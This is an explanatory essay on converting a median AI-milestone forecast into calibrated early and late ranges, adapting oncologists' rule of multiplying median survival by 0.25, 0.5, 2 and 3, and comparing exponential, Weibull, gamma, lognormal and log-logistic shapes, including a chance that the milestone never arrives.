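# Turning a median AI timeline forecast into calibrated worst and best case ranges

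## What a median forecast leaves out

An AI timeline forecast estimates when artificial intelligence will first reach a stated milestone. A milestone can be any capability whose arrival someone can date, from a narrow one, such as a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, to a broad one, such as outdoing skilled professionals at every kind of desk work. The waiting time is the time from the day of the forecast to the milestone's arrival. Forecasters often publish only the median, which is the waiting time by which they give the milestone a 50% chance of having arrived.

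"50% by ten years from now" is a median forecast. Two people can agree on it and still disagree about most of what a planner would want to know. One trusts a steady trend and doubts that it will change much. The other thinks progress depends on an idea that somebody might have next spring or in forty years. The table uses a lognormal distribution for each forecaster, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm, the log spread, is 0.5 for the first forecaster and 1.2 for the second.

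| | Narrow forecaster | Wide forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 3 years | 0.8% | 16% |
| 10% point | 5.3 years | 2.1 years |
| Median | 10 years | 10 years |
| 90% point | 19 years | 47 years |
| Chance of a wait longer than 30 years | 1.4% | 18% |

The second forecaster gives arrival within three years about twenty times the probability that the first does, but you can't tell this from their medians.

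Real forecasts can be at least as wide as the right-hand column. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought, reproduces a forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, for when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His median at the time was 2030, four years away, but he also gave a 10% chance that it would happen within one year and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25. Ord suspects that almost everyone would hear "4 years" as something like three to five. The median also changed. In November, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, 2026) put the chance of essentially the same milestone before 2028 at 35–65%.

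Readers given only a year also can't tell which statistic it is. In the distribution that Ord reproduces, Kokotajlo's most likely year, the mode, was 2028, but with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes newspapers for comparing the group's old most likely year with later figures of a different kind and reporting the difference as a change of mind. Kokotajlo's median did move, from 2028 in April 2025 to the end of 2030 in January 2026, but the newspapers' comparison didn't measure that change.

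Then there are the conditions. In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. AGI here meant a system that beats strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at a comparable cost, and the test of arrival was that most of the panel would agree it existed. All three dates assume arrival before 2100, though, and the median expert gave that only an 80% chance. Multiplying through, the chance by 2050 is nearer 40%, the overall median slips to about 2057, and the 90% point lies somewhere past 2100 or does not exist. (This treats the panel's median answers as one person's beliefs, so it is rough.)

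### Ranges, and how to check them

A quantile is the waiting time within which arrival has a chosen probability. The median is the 50% quantile. The wide forecaster's 10% quantile is 2.1 years, so there is a 10% chance of arrival by then. The 90% quantile is 47 years, so there is a 10% chance that it takes longer. The interval from 2.1 to 47 years is an 80% range.

A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the events they give an 80% chance happen. The corresponding measure for ranges is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside them. If seven of ten milestones arrive within a forecaster's 80% ranges, coverage is 70%. That would be weak evidence of overconfidence, since a perfectly calibrated forecaster would get seven or fewer inside about a third of the time by chance. This calculation assumes the ten outcomes are independent.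 If one strong new model reaches several milestones at once, those milestones provide less evidence than the same number of independent outcomes would.

Wide ranges make good coverage easy, so forecasts should also be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow their ranges are. A range of 5 to 19 years is sharper than one of 2 to 47. *Simple Macroeconomic Forecast Distributions for the G7 Economies* (Becker, Krüger and Schienle, 2024) notes that a forecast with all its probability on one point is perfectly sharp but probably badly calibrated. Treating a single date as certain amounts to making such a forecast. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) proposed what is now the usual aim, to make ranges as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

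In a simple game, a number is drawn from a standard bell curve, and the outcome is then drawn from an equally wide bell curve centred on that number. One forecaster sees the first number and bases each forecast on it. Another ignores it and always forecasts the long-run distribution of outcomes. Both forecasters' 80% ranges contain the outcome 80% of the time, but the informed forecaster's ranges are about 29% narrower.

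Gneiting and colleagues cite an example from Hamill in which a master forecaster assigns each forecast at random to one of three students. One student errs high, another errs low, and the third is too unsure. Their pooled record looks almost perfectly calibrated, although every forecast in it is wrong. Something similar could happen to a range tested on a mix of AI milestones. It might run too early for mathematics and too late for robotics, and still show excellent coverage overall.

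The remaining complication is that some milestones are censored, meaning they have not arrived by the time someone checks. Suppose a forecaster in December 2020 gave a milestone a median of eight years, and it still has not arrived in December 2026. We then know only that the wait is more than six years. Leaving out such cases biases the sample toward milestones that arrived quickly, which makes forecasters look as though they expected milestones too late.

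### Why the multiple applies to the wait

The simplest way to add a range to a median is to multiply the median waiting time by two fixed numbers, such as 0.25 and 3. A median of ten years then gives a range of 2.5 to 30 years. *Voluntary assisted dying* describes how cancer doctors do this with survival times, using a quarter of the median, half to double the median, and three times the median.

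The multiplication has to apply to the wait between the forecast and the median date, because calendar years count from an arbitrary start. Calculating the band therefore requires the date of the forecast as well as the median date. Someone who in January 2027 puts the median at January 2037 has a ten-year wait and a band from mid-2029 to 2057. If the milestone has still not arrived in January 2032 and the forecaster keeps the same median, the wait is five years and the band runs from spring 2033 to 2047.

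Using fixed multiples also assumes that uncertainty, measured in years, grows in proportion to the median. With multiples of 0.25 and 3, a one-year median gives a range of three months to three years, and a forty-year median gives a range of 10 to 120 years. Whether forecast errors scale this way is an empirical question.

The band is lopsided in years, as it should be. In 1982 the biologist Stephen Jay Gould learned that he had a cancer with a median survival of eight months. In *The Median Isn't the Message*, a reprinted essay, Gould (2013) writes that most people would take this to mean "I will probably be dead in eight months". He reasoned that the shorter half of the survival times had to fall between zero and eight months, while the longer half could extend for years. He lived until 2002, roughly thirty times the median. The wait for an AI milestone also can't be less than zero and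 has no fixed upper limit. Ord's own forecast in the Forethought essay, for AI powerful enough to transform the world, has a median of 2038, about twelve years away. His 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years, which extends about nine years below the median and 88 above it.

Gould also cautions that a survival distribution holds only for a given set of circumstances. His distribution was for conventional treatment, but he was on an experimental one. The same caution applies to AI timeline forecasts.

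*Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* bases the worst case on the shortest 10% of survival times and the best case on the longest 10%. (Its percentiles count the patients still alive, so its 90th percentile corresponds to the 10% point in a forecast of when AI will arrive.) These labels don't suit AI forecasts, because people disagree about whether early or late arrival is worse. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn that arrival within one to four years would radically compress the institutional preparation they describe, or overtake it altogether, which would make early arrival the worst case. But 57.5% of the experts polled by the Forecasting Research Institute expect AI's effect on the United States over the next twenty years to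 be positive, and for someone waiting for a cure that AI might help to find, a late arrival is worse. The terms "early edge" and "late edge" describe the two ends of a band without implying which is worse.

### Doubt, disagreement and past error

Two ranges with the same endpoints can mean different things. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* uses guessed 80% ranges to plot published forecasts side by side, because researchers had reported such different types of intervals. Even when the percentage is known, a range may express one forecaster's uncertainty, the disagreement among several forecasters, or the size of past forecasting errors.

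Each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between forecasters both widen a pooled forecast. When several forecasters' distributions are pooled with equal weight, the variance of the pool equals the average of their individual variances plus the variance of their means. Suppose two forecasters expect mean waits of 6 and 14 years, each with a standard deviation of 3 years. Their average individual variance is 9 and the variance of their means is 16, so the pool has a variance of 25, or a standard deviation of 5 years. If they discuss it and both move their means to 10 years without becoming any more certain, the pool's standard deviation falls to 3 years.

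Economists have distinguished each forecaster's own uncertainty from disagreement between forecasters since Zarnowitz and Lambros did so in 1987, according to Vansteenberghe (2024), in *Uncertain and Asymmetric Forecasts*. *Tolerable Inflation, Intolerable Uncertainty* (2026) reports that individual uncertainty made up about nine-tenths of the pooled variance in a survey of inflation forecasters when inflation was at its target. A range based only on the spread of their central forecasts would have missed that share of the variance. When inflation was below target, the forecasters disagreed more, but each remained as confident as before.

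Disagreement probably accounts for a larger share of the uncertainty in AI forecasting than that. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. Still, a chart of a dozen experts' medians shows only how far apart those medians are. The spread could be narrow because the experts all read the same few papers.

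A forecaster's stated uncertainty and the disagreement among forecasters can both differ from how wrong the forecasts turn out to be. In August 2026, the most aggressive of the model-based distributions from Lifland and colleagues put less than a 4% chance on AI speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. In November, they estimated the speed-up at 1.7 times. One such surprise proves little, since events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25, but it shows why a forecaster's stated uncertainty needs to be checked against outcomes.

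So fixed multiples would have to come from the record of past errors. Becker and colleagues do the equivalent for economic growth and inflation. They take a published International Monetary Fund forecast and collect the sizes of the Fund's past errors at the same distance ahead. They then find the size that, say, 80% of those errors did not exceed, and add it to and subtract it from the forecast. The resulting ranges contain the actual outcome at close to the stated rate. Becker and colleagues also cite several studies in which ranges based on past errors did as well as or better than forecasters' own stated probabilities.

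Adding and subtracting past errors can give a waiting time a range that starts in the past. If past forecasts have missed by up to six years, a four-year median gets a range that starts two years ago. The observed-to-forecast ratio, which is the actual waiting time divided by the forecaster's median, avoids this problem. It is 1 when the forecast was exactly right, 0.5 when the milestone took half as long as forecast, and 2 when it took twice as long. The 10% and 90% points of many such ratios are the two multiples.

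In the economic version, Becker and colleagues note that when past errors mostly run in one direction, a range built from signed errors can exclude the forecast it is meant to surround. They avoid this by ignoring the direction of the errors, which amounts to assuming that forecasts are too high as often as too low. If AI forecasters have mostly expected milestones later than they arrived, a calibrated range might lie mostly earlier than the median, and centering it on the median would discard the evidence of that bias.

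The larger difficulty is the limited record for checking forecasts. Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can score forecasts of AGI because, by their reckoning, it has not arrived. They add that good calibration on short, well-specified questions does not guarantee good calibration on long, vague ones. The available outcomes are for narrower milestones, and many are censored. The question is whether we can use them to find two fixed multiples that turn a median waiting time into a range that contains the outcome as often as the forecaster claims.

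## How doctors turn median survival into three scenarios

When a patient with incurable cancer asks how long they have, the oncologist usually starts from the median survival time of similar patients. Since the early 2000s, a group of cancer doctors in Sydney has been working on the rule that turns this median into a worst case, a typical case and a best case. Nahm, Stockler and colleagues (2022), in *Using three scenarios to explain life expectancy in advanced cancer*, use these steps:

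1. Estimate the median survival time of a group of patients like this one.
2. Take a quarter of the median. About 10% of patients should die before then, which is the worst case.
3. Take half the median and double the median. About 50% of patients should die between those two times, which is the typical case.
4. Take three times the median. About 10% of patients should live longer than that, which is the best case.

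If median survival is 12 months, the worst case is less than 3 months, the typical case is 6 to 24 months, and the best case is 36 months or more. These scenarios cover only 70% of patients. Another 15% should die between 3 and 6 months, and the remaining 15% between 24 and 36 months. For someone who wants a single range, the most important numbers are 3 and 36 months, since 80% of patients should die between them.

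In clinical papers, which count survivors, the 3-month mark is the 90th percentile and the 36-month mark is the 10th.

An earlier version of the rule gave a wider range. Stockler, Tattersall and colleagues (2005), in *Disarming the guarded prognosis*, put the worst case at one sixth of the median and the best case at three to four times the median. For a 12-month median, that gives 2 months and 36 to 48 months. They based these numbers on the exponential distribution, which closely matched how long their patients lived. They also advised doctors to adjust the group's median for the individual before multiplying, to adjust the two ends afterwards for any remaining factors, and to leave the results deliberately rough.

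Patients seem to like the format. Nahm and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 505 people with experience of cancer, in which 88% preferred three scenarios and 5% preferred a single median.

### Tests on patients

Stockler and colleagues asked 11 oncologists about new outpatients whom they did not expect to cure. For each patient, the oncologist wrote down estimates of how long 90%, 50% and the best 10% of similar patients would live. The oncologists did this for 102 of the 205 eligible patients, probably the more straightforward ones. After a median follow-up of 35 months, 86 of the 102 had died.

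Half the patients lived at least as long as their oncologist's median. Ten percent died before the worst-case time and 17% outlived the best-case time, so the oncologists' 80% ranges contained about 73% of the outcomes. The share who died before the worst-case time matched the intended 10%, but the best-case times were probably too early. If the true share outliving them were 10%, chance would put 17 or more of the 102 patients beyond them only about one time in 40. Stockler and colleagues expected longer follow-up to show even more clearly that the oncologists had underestimated how long the longest survivors would live.

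The medians were poor predictions for individuals. Only 29% came within a third of the patient's actual survival time, and only 5% of patients died within a month of the predicted time. The multiples can still work because they require only that oncologists overestimate about as often as they underestimate, and that the size of their errors is predictable.

The early multiples gave somewhat too wide a set of ranges when applied to the same medians. The range from half to double the median covered 61% of patients, against a target of 50%. Only 4% died within the first sixth of their median survival time, and 6% lived at least three to four times their median, against a target of 10% for each group. A quarter therefore looks like a better worst-case multiple than a sixth.

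Nahm and colleagues recorded their predictions, then tested the current multiples on new patients. Between 2012 and 2016, 33 oncologists estimated median survival for 222 patients who wanted to hear numbers. A web tool multiplied each median and printed a summary for the patient to take home. Of the patients, 7% died within a quarter of their median, 51% lived for half to double their median, and 13% lived more than three times their median. So 80% lived between a quarter and three times their median, which is the share that range was meant to cover.

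This match is less certain than it looks, because the 95% confidence interval for the best case runs from 8% to 23%. The oncologists also volunteered for the study and may have picked patients who would welcome the conversation.

Some patients were still alive when the study ended, so Nahm and colleagues needed a way to count them. They divided each patient's observed survival by the oncologist's median. For a patient who has died, this gives an exact ratio. For one who is still alive, the ratio is censored. With a 12-month median and 18 months survived so far, it is at least 1.5. The standard way to combine the two kinds of information is the Kaplan–Meier method. It goes through the ratios in order and, at each death, multiplies the running share of survivors by the fraction of the remaining patients who got past that point. An example with five invented patients:

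| Ratio | What happened | Patients remaining | Share surviving past this ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | Died | 5 | 4/5 = 80% |
| 0.8 | Died | 4 | 80% × 3/4 = 60% |
| 1.5 | Alive at last check | 3 | 60% |
| 1.8 | Died | 2 | 60% × 1/2 = 30% |
| 3.5 | Died | 1 | 0% |

The patient who was still alive counts as a survivor up to 1.5 times their median and then drops out of the calculation. The method estimates that 30% of such patients live more than twice their median. Leaving that patient out would lower the estimate to 25%, and treating the last check as a death would lower it to 20%, so both shortcuts make survival look too short. The method assumes that patients who drop out have the same prospects as those who remain.

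The same calculation works for the observed-to-forecast ratios of AI milestones. Milestones that have not arrived yet take the place of patients who are still alive.

### Where the multiples fit and where they fail

The results of the tests on patients depend both on whether oncologists can estimate a median and on whether survival times spread out around the median in the proportions that the rule assumes. You can check the spread alone with published drug trials, because each trial's survival curve shows the actual median. You multiply that median by 0.25, 0.5, 2 and 3 and see whether the results are close to the times by which 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% of the patients had died.

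*How long have I got?* (Kiely, Soon and colleagues, 2011) did this for 36 trials of chemotherapy in 13,083 women with advanced breast cancer. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in men starting systemic therapies* (West, Kiely and Stockler, 2014) covered 23 trials in 13,909 men with advanced prostate cancer. *Beyond the median* (2024) covered 25 trials of hormone-blocking treatment in 10,566 patients with breast cancer.

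More recent reviews covered immunotherapy drugs, which help the patient's immune system attack the tumour. *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* used 15 trials with 8,025 patients, some on immunotherapy and others on targeted drugs, which act on particular mutations in the tumour. *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* used 18 lung cancer trials with 14,515 participants. The table gives the share of survival curves for which each multiple was accurate.

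| Treatment | 0.25 × median | 0.5 × median | 2 × median | 3 × median | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy, breast cancer | 73% | 97% | 95% | 96% | Kiely and colleagues |
| Various drugs, prostate cancer | 72% | 89% | 84% | 84% | West and colleagues |
| Hormone-blocking drugs, breast cancer | 80% | 93% | 76% | Too few curves | *Beyond the median* |
| Targeted drugs, melanoma | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | Too few curves | No curves | *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* |
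| Immunotherapy, melanoma | 0 of 10 | 3 of 10 | Too few curves | No curves | *Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* |
| Immunotherapy alone, lung cancer | 1 of 9 | 3 of 9 | Too few curves | Too few curves | *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* |
| Immunotherapy with chemotherapy, lung cancer | 7 of 13 | 13 of 13 | Too few curves | Too few curves | *Scenarios for Survival from Randomized Trials of Immune Checkpoint Inhibitors* |

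(For melanoma immunotherapy at half the median, the paper's abstract gives 43%, but its text and its group-by-group results both come to 3 of 10, so 30% is the figure to use.)

The reviews defined "accurate" loosely. The breast and prostate reviews accepted any estimate between 0.75 and 1.33 times the true value, and the immunotherapy reviews were slightly more lenient. For example, if 10% of patients had died by 3 months, an estimate of 4 months for that point counted as accurate, although perhaps 15% had died by then.

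The spread varies even among the older treatments. In trials of the chemotherapy drug docetaxel as a first treatment for prostate cancer, West and colleagues found an average median of 19 months, with an average worst case of 7 months and best case of 40. The rule would have given about 5 and 57 months, a range too wide at both ends for these men.

With immunotherapy the error is much larger, and at the early end it runs in the opposite direction. Among melanoma patients whose first treatment was a single immunotherapy drug, median survival averaged 36.5 months. A quarter of that is about 9 months, but a tenth of the patients had died by 4.4 months. Patients whose first treatment was a combination of targeted drugs had a shorter median, 24.4 months, but it took longer for a tenth of them to die, 6.2 months. These were different trials with different patients, so the comparison is loose, but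 it shows that the median can get longer while the time until a tenth of patients have died stays the same or even gets shorter.

One sixth of the median was an accurate estimate of the worst case in 60% of the melanoma immunotherapy groups, and one third of the median was an accurate estimate of the lower end of the typical range in 90%. Those multiples were chosen because they fit these ten survival curves, so they still need testing on others.

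The usual explanation is that immunotherapy does little for some patients, whose cancer progresses, but shrinks the tumour in others and keeps it under control for years. The ASCO Post's *Expert Point of View* (2017) reports that survival levelled off at around 21–25% in one set of lung cancer trials, and quotes the oncologist Ann Silk, who explains that conventional statistical models assume nobody survives in the long term. Ouwens (2019) also found, in another lung cancer trial, that standard curves fitted to the early data generally underestimated later survival, while models that treated a fraction of patients as "cured" did better.

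The clinical rule breaks when a group mixes patients who respond to a drug with patients who don't. Suppose 60% of patients don't respond, and their survival follows the rule exactly, with a median of 12 months. The other 40% respond and live for at least ten years. By 3 months, 10% of the non-responders have died, which is 6% of the whole group. The share of the whole group that has died rises to 15% by 6 months, 45% by 24 months, and 54% by 36 months, so the group's median survival is about 30 months.

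A doctor who applies the multiples to that median gets a worst case of 7.5 months and a best case of 90 months. But a tenth of the patients die within just over 4 months, and nearly a fifth within 7.5. At 90 months about 40% are still alive, rather than 10%. The responders raise the median to 30 months without postponing any of the early deaths, so multiples of the median no longer give the right worst and best cases. If more than half the patients responded, the group's median would be ten years or more, and would not describe any patient who didn't respond.

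In the lung cancer trials, you couldn't have predicted this from the median. Median survival was typically 17 months in the groups on immunotherapy alone and 18 months in the groups that also had chemotherapy, but half the median was accurate in a third of the immunotherapy-only groups and in all of the combination groups. Perhaps chemotherapy prevents some of the early deaths among people whom immunotherapy doesn't help. You need another source of information about the shape of the survival curve.

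### What AI forecasts would need

The clinical rule works when the medians are unbiased, there are many similar cases, outcomes come quickly and the survival curve keeps its shape. AI forecasts have trouble meeting each of these conditions, some more than others.

Oncologists' medians are often, but not always, unbiased. In *Performance of clinician prediction of survival in oncology outpatients with advanced cancer*, eight oncologists predicted survival for 200 outpatients, and their predictions were too short for 43.5% and too long for 23%. Stockler and colleagues describe an older study of 468 hospice patients with a median survival of 24 days, in which 63% of doctors' predictions were too long by more than a third. They suggest that many of those doctors were generalists less familiar with advanced cancer.

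A biased median makes the range much less accurate. If a doctor's medians are twice as long as they should be, a quarter of the stated median is half of the true one, and by then 25% of patients have died instead of 10%. A steady bias is easy to correct. If AI milestones reliably took half as long as forecasters expected, you could halve both multiples, from 0.25 and 3 to 0.125 and 1.5. A changing bias is harder to correct, because forecasters who have been surprised by fast progress shorten their medians, and a correction based on their old forecasts would then shorten them again.

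The need for similar cases is harder to meet in AI forecasting. An oncologist who knew a group's median survival exactly still couldn't tell which patients would die early, but that spread comes from real differences between patients, and anyone with enough records can measure it. An AI milestone arrives only once, so a forecaster has no comparable set of outcomes to count. A 10% chance that it arrives by 2029 mostly expresses the forecaster's ignorance of how hard the milestone is and how fast the field will move.

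A spread that comes from ignorance can differ between forecasts. A forecaster may know that scores on a benchmark have been rising steadily and have only a little further to go, but have almost no idea when a robot will be able to repair the plumbing in an unfamiliar house. Using the same pair of multiples for both forecasts would give a range that is too wide for the benchmark and too narrow for the robot.

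Errors in milestone forecasts are also likely to be correlated, since one advance can bring several milestones early, while one patient's early death has little bearing on how long the next patient lives. Among 222 independent patients, the coverage of a perfectly calibrated 80% range would typically be within about 3 percentage points of 80%. For 30 independent milestones, the typical deviation is about 7 points. If we assume, for illustration, that the hits and misses of those milestones have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the typical deviation is about 29 points, and the 30 outcomes provide about as much information as two independent ones. A range could therefore look well calibrated on one decade's milestones and miss most of the next decade's.

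I don't think this rules out the method, or at least the clinical studies suggest a way around part of the problem.

Nahm and colleagues' patients had pancreatic, lung, bowel, prostate and other cancers, and their medians ranged from 2 to 96 months. They were alike in that an oncologist had estimated a median for each of them. Someone could similarly pool AI forecasts instead of AI milestones. "10%" would then mean that in one out of ten forecasts of this kind, the milestone arrived within a certain fraction of the median. This is a real frequency, although it describes forecasters as much as it describes AI.

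Old forecasts are a useful guide only if the new ones resemble them. *Survival times of patients with metastatic non-small cell lung cancer* (Parry, Della-Fiorentina and colleagues, 2014) compared 67 patients in ordinary practice with patients in chemotherapy trials. Median survival was 9 months in both groups, but a quarter of the patients in ordinary practice had died by 3 months, while in the trials a quarter had died by 5 months, probably because trials select fitter patients. The AI milestones that people can date are also a selected group, because someone had to define a clear test for each one. Multiples of the median that fit those milestones may not fit "AI that can do any desk job".

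A range can't be checked until the outcomes are known. Stockler and colleagues could check most of theirs within three years, but even in medicine the late end of a range is hard to test when patients live longer. None of the 21 treatment groups in the melanoma review had follow-up long enough to show when 90% of patients had died, and only four curves in *Beyond the median* did. So the evidence for "three times the median" comes mostly from patients whose median survival was about two years or less.

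With a batch of ten-year AI forecasts, forecasters could learn within a few years that they set the early end of the range too late, but they will have to wait three decades to test the late end. They can check forecasts with medians of a year or two much sooner, but applying the multiples from those to a twenty-year forecast assumes that errors grow in proportion to the median.

The shape of the curve may be the most serious difficulty, since many people's views about AI resemble the immunotherapy mixture. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that present methods will reach some milestone, with a median of 4 years if they do and a wait of more than 40 years if they don't. This is the earlier example with each month changed to a third of a year. The overall median is about 10 years, so the multiples give a range of 2.5 to 30 years. But the forecaster's beliefs imply nearly a 20% chance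 of arrival within 2.5 years and a 40% chance of a wait longer than 30 years.

*Estimating scenarios for survival time in patients with advanced melanoma* suggests that, for patients on immunotherapy, doctors might do better to give the percentage alive at one, two and five years. A forecaster with a divided view of AI could likewise give the chance of arrival by 2028, 2030 and 2040, along with the chance that present methods are enough.

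## What each distribution shape implies for the range

The clinical multiples failed for immunotherapy, even though the reviewers knew each group's median exactly, because the survival curves had a different shape. A median AI forecast likewise gives only the middle of the distribution, so someone has to choose a shape for the rest before calculating any multiples.

Five standard distributions cover most of the choices. They differ mainly in the hazard, which is the chance that the milestone arrives in the next short period if it hasn't arrived yet. In the table, m is the median waiting time, t is any waiting time, and p is a probability such as 10% or 90%. Multiplying m by the last column gives the waiting time by which the milestone has arrived with probability p.

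| Distribution | Hazard over time | Chance that the wait is longer than t | Multiple of the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Constant | 2^(−t/m) | log₂(1/(1−p)) |
| Weibull, shape k | Rises if k is above 1, falls if k is below 1 | 2^(−(t/m)^k) | The exponential's multiple, to the power 1/k |
| Gamma, shape a | Rises towards a ceiling if a is above 1, falls towards a floor if a is below 1 | No simple formula in general | Needs software |
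| Lognormal, log spread σ | Rises, then falls | Share of a standard bell curve above ln(t/m)/σ | e^(σz) |
| Log-logistic, shape b | Rises, then falls, if b is above 1; otherwise always falls | 1/(1+(t/m)^b) | (p/(1−p))^(1/b) |

(In the lognormal row, z is the point on a standard bell curve with probability p below it. It is −1.28 at 10%, −0.67 at 25%, 0.67 at 75% and 1.28 at 90%.)

With an exponential distribution, the chance of arrival in the next year stays the same however long the wait has been, as with the decay of a radioactive atom. A milestone might follow this pattern if it depends on one idea that somebody could have on any day and nobody can tell whether they are getting close. The probability that the milestone still hasn't arrived halves with each median wait that passes, so it is 25% after two median waits and 10% after about 3.3.

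The Weibull distribution adds a parameter, k, that controls how the hazard changes over time. At k = 1 the distribution is the exponential. At k = 2 the hazard grows in proportion to the time since the forecast, so it is twice as high after ten years as after five. That suits a milestone that researchers approach through steady progress, such as a benchmark on which scores climb every year.

When k is below 1, the hazard falls over time. This can happen even in a field that keeps improving, because a forecast's hazard also reflects what the forecaster learns by waiting. Suppose a forecaster gives equal credence to two theories, an exponential with a median of 2 years and an exponential with a median of 20. Their hazard starts at about 19% a year. After five years with no arrival, their credence in the fast theory has dropped from 50% to 17%, and their hazard has dropped to about 9% a year,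 even though the hazard under each theory is constant.

A gamma distribution with a whole-number shape a describes the total time to complete a steps in sequence, each with the same constant hazard. With a = 2, a milestone needs two breakthroughs, and work on the second can't start until the first is done. The hazard starts at zero and rises towards the hazard of a single step. The chance of a wait longer than t is (1+x)e^(−x), where x is 1.68 times t/m and m is the median.

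The lognormal distribution suits a wait that is the product of several uncertain factors, since the logarithms of the factors add up and sums tend towards a bell curve. Its hazard starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. For σ = 1, the peak comes at about 0.6 of the median. Roughly speaking, the hazard starts low because the milestone needs some minimum amount of work, and it declines later because a long delay suggests that the milestone is harder than people thought.

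The log-logistic has a similar hazard and much simpler arithmetic, because the odds of arrival by time t are (t/m)^b, where m is the median. If the quartiles fall at half and double the median, every doubling of the wait triples the odds, from 1:3 to 1:1 to 3:1. The odds are therefore 1:9 (a 10% chance) at a quarter of the median and 9:1 (a 90% chance) at four times the median.

| Distribution | 10% point | 25% point | 75% point | 90% point |
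|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull, k = 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.17 | 4.0 | 11 |
| Gamma, a = 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 2.9 | 5.9 |
| Log-logistic, b = 1 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 3.0 | 9.0 |
| Exponential | 0.15 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| Log-logistic, b = 1.58 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 1.96 | 3.6 |
| Gamma, a = 2 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Weibull, k = 2 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 1.9 |
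| Clinical rule | 0.25 | 0.5 | 2 | 3 |

The exponential, the log-logistic with b = 1.58 and the lognormal with σ = 1 are hard to tell apart in the middle. The range from half to double the median holds 46%, 50% and 51% of their outcomes, respectively, so a test on a couple of hundred cases would barely distinguish them. They differ more in the tails. With a ten-year median, the 10th percentile is a year and a half away for the exponential and nearly three years away for the lognormal.

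The clinical rule isn't any of these. A gamma with a shape of 1.5 comes close, at 0.25, 0.51, 1.7 and 2.6.

### One multiple fixes the rest

Apart from the exponential, each of these distributions has two parameters. The median fixes one, and any other percentile, stated as a multiple of the median, fixes the other. A forecaster who gives a median of ten years and a 10% chance of arrival within 2.5 years therefore also sets the late edge of the range by choosing one of these distributions, even if they haven't thought about it.

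| Distribution with a median of 10 years and a 10% point of 2.5 years | Second parameter | 90% point | 99% point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | k = 1.36 | 24 years | 40 years |
| Gamma | a = 1.52 | 26 years | 47 years |
| Lognormal | σ = 1.08 | 40 years | 124 years |
| Log-logistic | b = 1.58 | 40 years | 182 years |

Four forecasters could agree on the median and on the chance of an early arrival, and still put the 90% point anywhere from 24 to 40 years away. For the lognormal and log-logistic distributions, the early and late multiples of the median are always reciprocals, so an early multiple of 0.25 requires a late multiple of 4. Neither distribution can produce the clinical pair of 0.25 and 3.

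Forecasters can check the early edge of a range long before the late one. They could use a distribution to calculate the late edge from the early one instead of waiting, but the table shows that the result would depend mostly on which distribution they picked.

### Adding a chance of never

All five distributions assume that the milestone arrives eventually. Many forecasters don't believe that, or think that if present methods fail, the wait could be so long that its exact length is irrelevant. The simplest way to include this view is a mixture that assigns some share of the probability, say 10%, to "never or very late" and the remaining 90% to an ordinary distribution.

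You can find a percentile of the mixture by dividing it by the probability that AI ever arrives, then looking up the result in the ordinary distribution. If there is a 10% chance that AI never arrives, the overall median is the time by which the ordinary distribution reaches 50/90, or 55.6%. The overall 90th percentile would require 90/90, or 100%, which these distributions don't reach in any finite time. The table shows the results for a lognormal with σ = 1 and a median of ten years.

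| Chance of never | 10% point | Median | 75% point | 90% point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.8 years | 10 years | 20 years | 36 years |
| 5% | 2.9 years | 10.7 years | 22 years | 51 years |
| 10% | 3.0 years | 11.5 years | 26 years | None |
| 20% | 3.2 years | 13.8 years | 46 years | None |

A 5% chance that the AI never arrives adds 15 years to the late edge and about a month to the early edge. At 10%, the range has no late edge, and the early edge moves later by about two months. If the forecaster has already included the chance of never in a ten-year median, the early edge instead moves slightly earlier, from 2.8 to 2.6 years. A small chance of never therefore matters much more when planning for a late arrival than for an early one.

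If there is a large chance that the event never happens, the early multiple is also wrong. When that chance is 40%, the overall median is 26 years but the 10% point is 3.8 years, or 0.14 of the median. The same thing happened in the immunotherapy example, where 40% of patients responded. When the chance is 50% or more, there is no finite median to multiply.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, which leaves 20% for a later arrival or none at all. For a forecast like this, it makes more sense to publish the early end of the range, the median and the chance that AGI never arrives than to invent a late end.

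### When nothing has arrived yet

A range should also change as time passes. If s years pass with no arrival, the forecaster deletes the part of the distribution before s and rescales the rest to add up to 100%. The new median is the time at which the chance of a longer wait has fallen to half of what it was at s.

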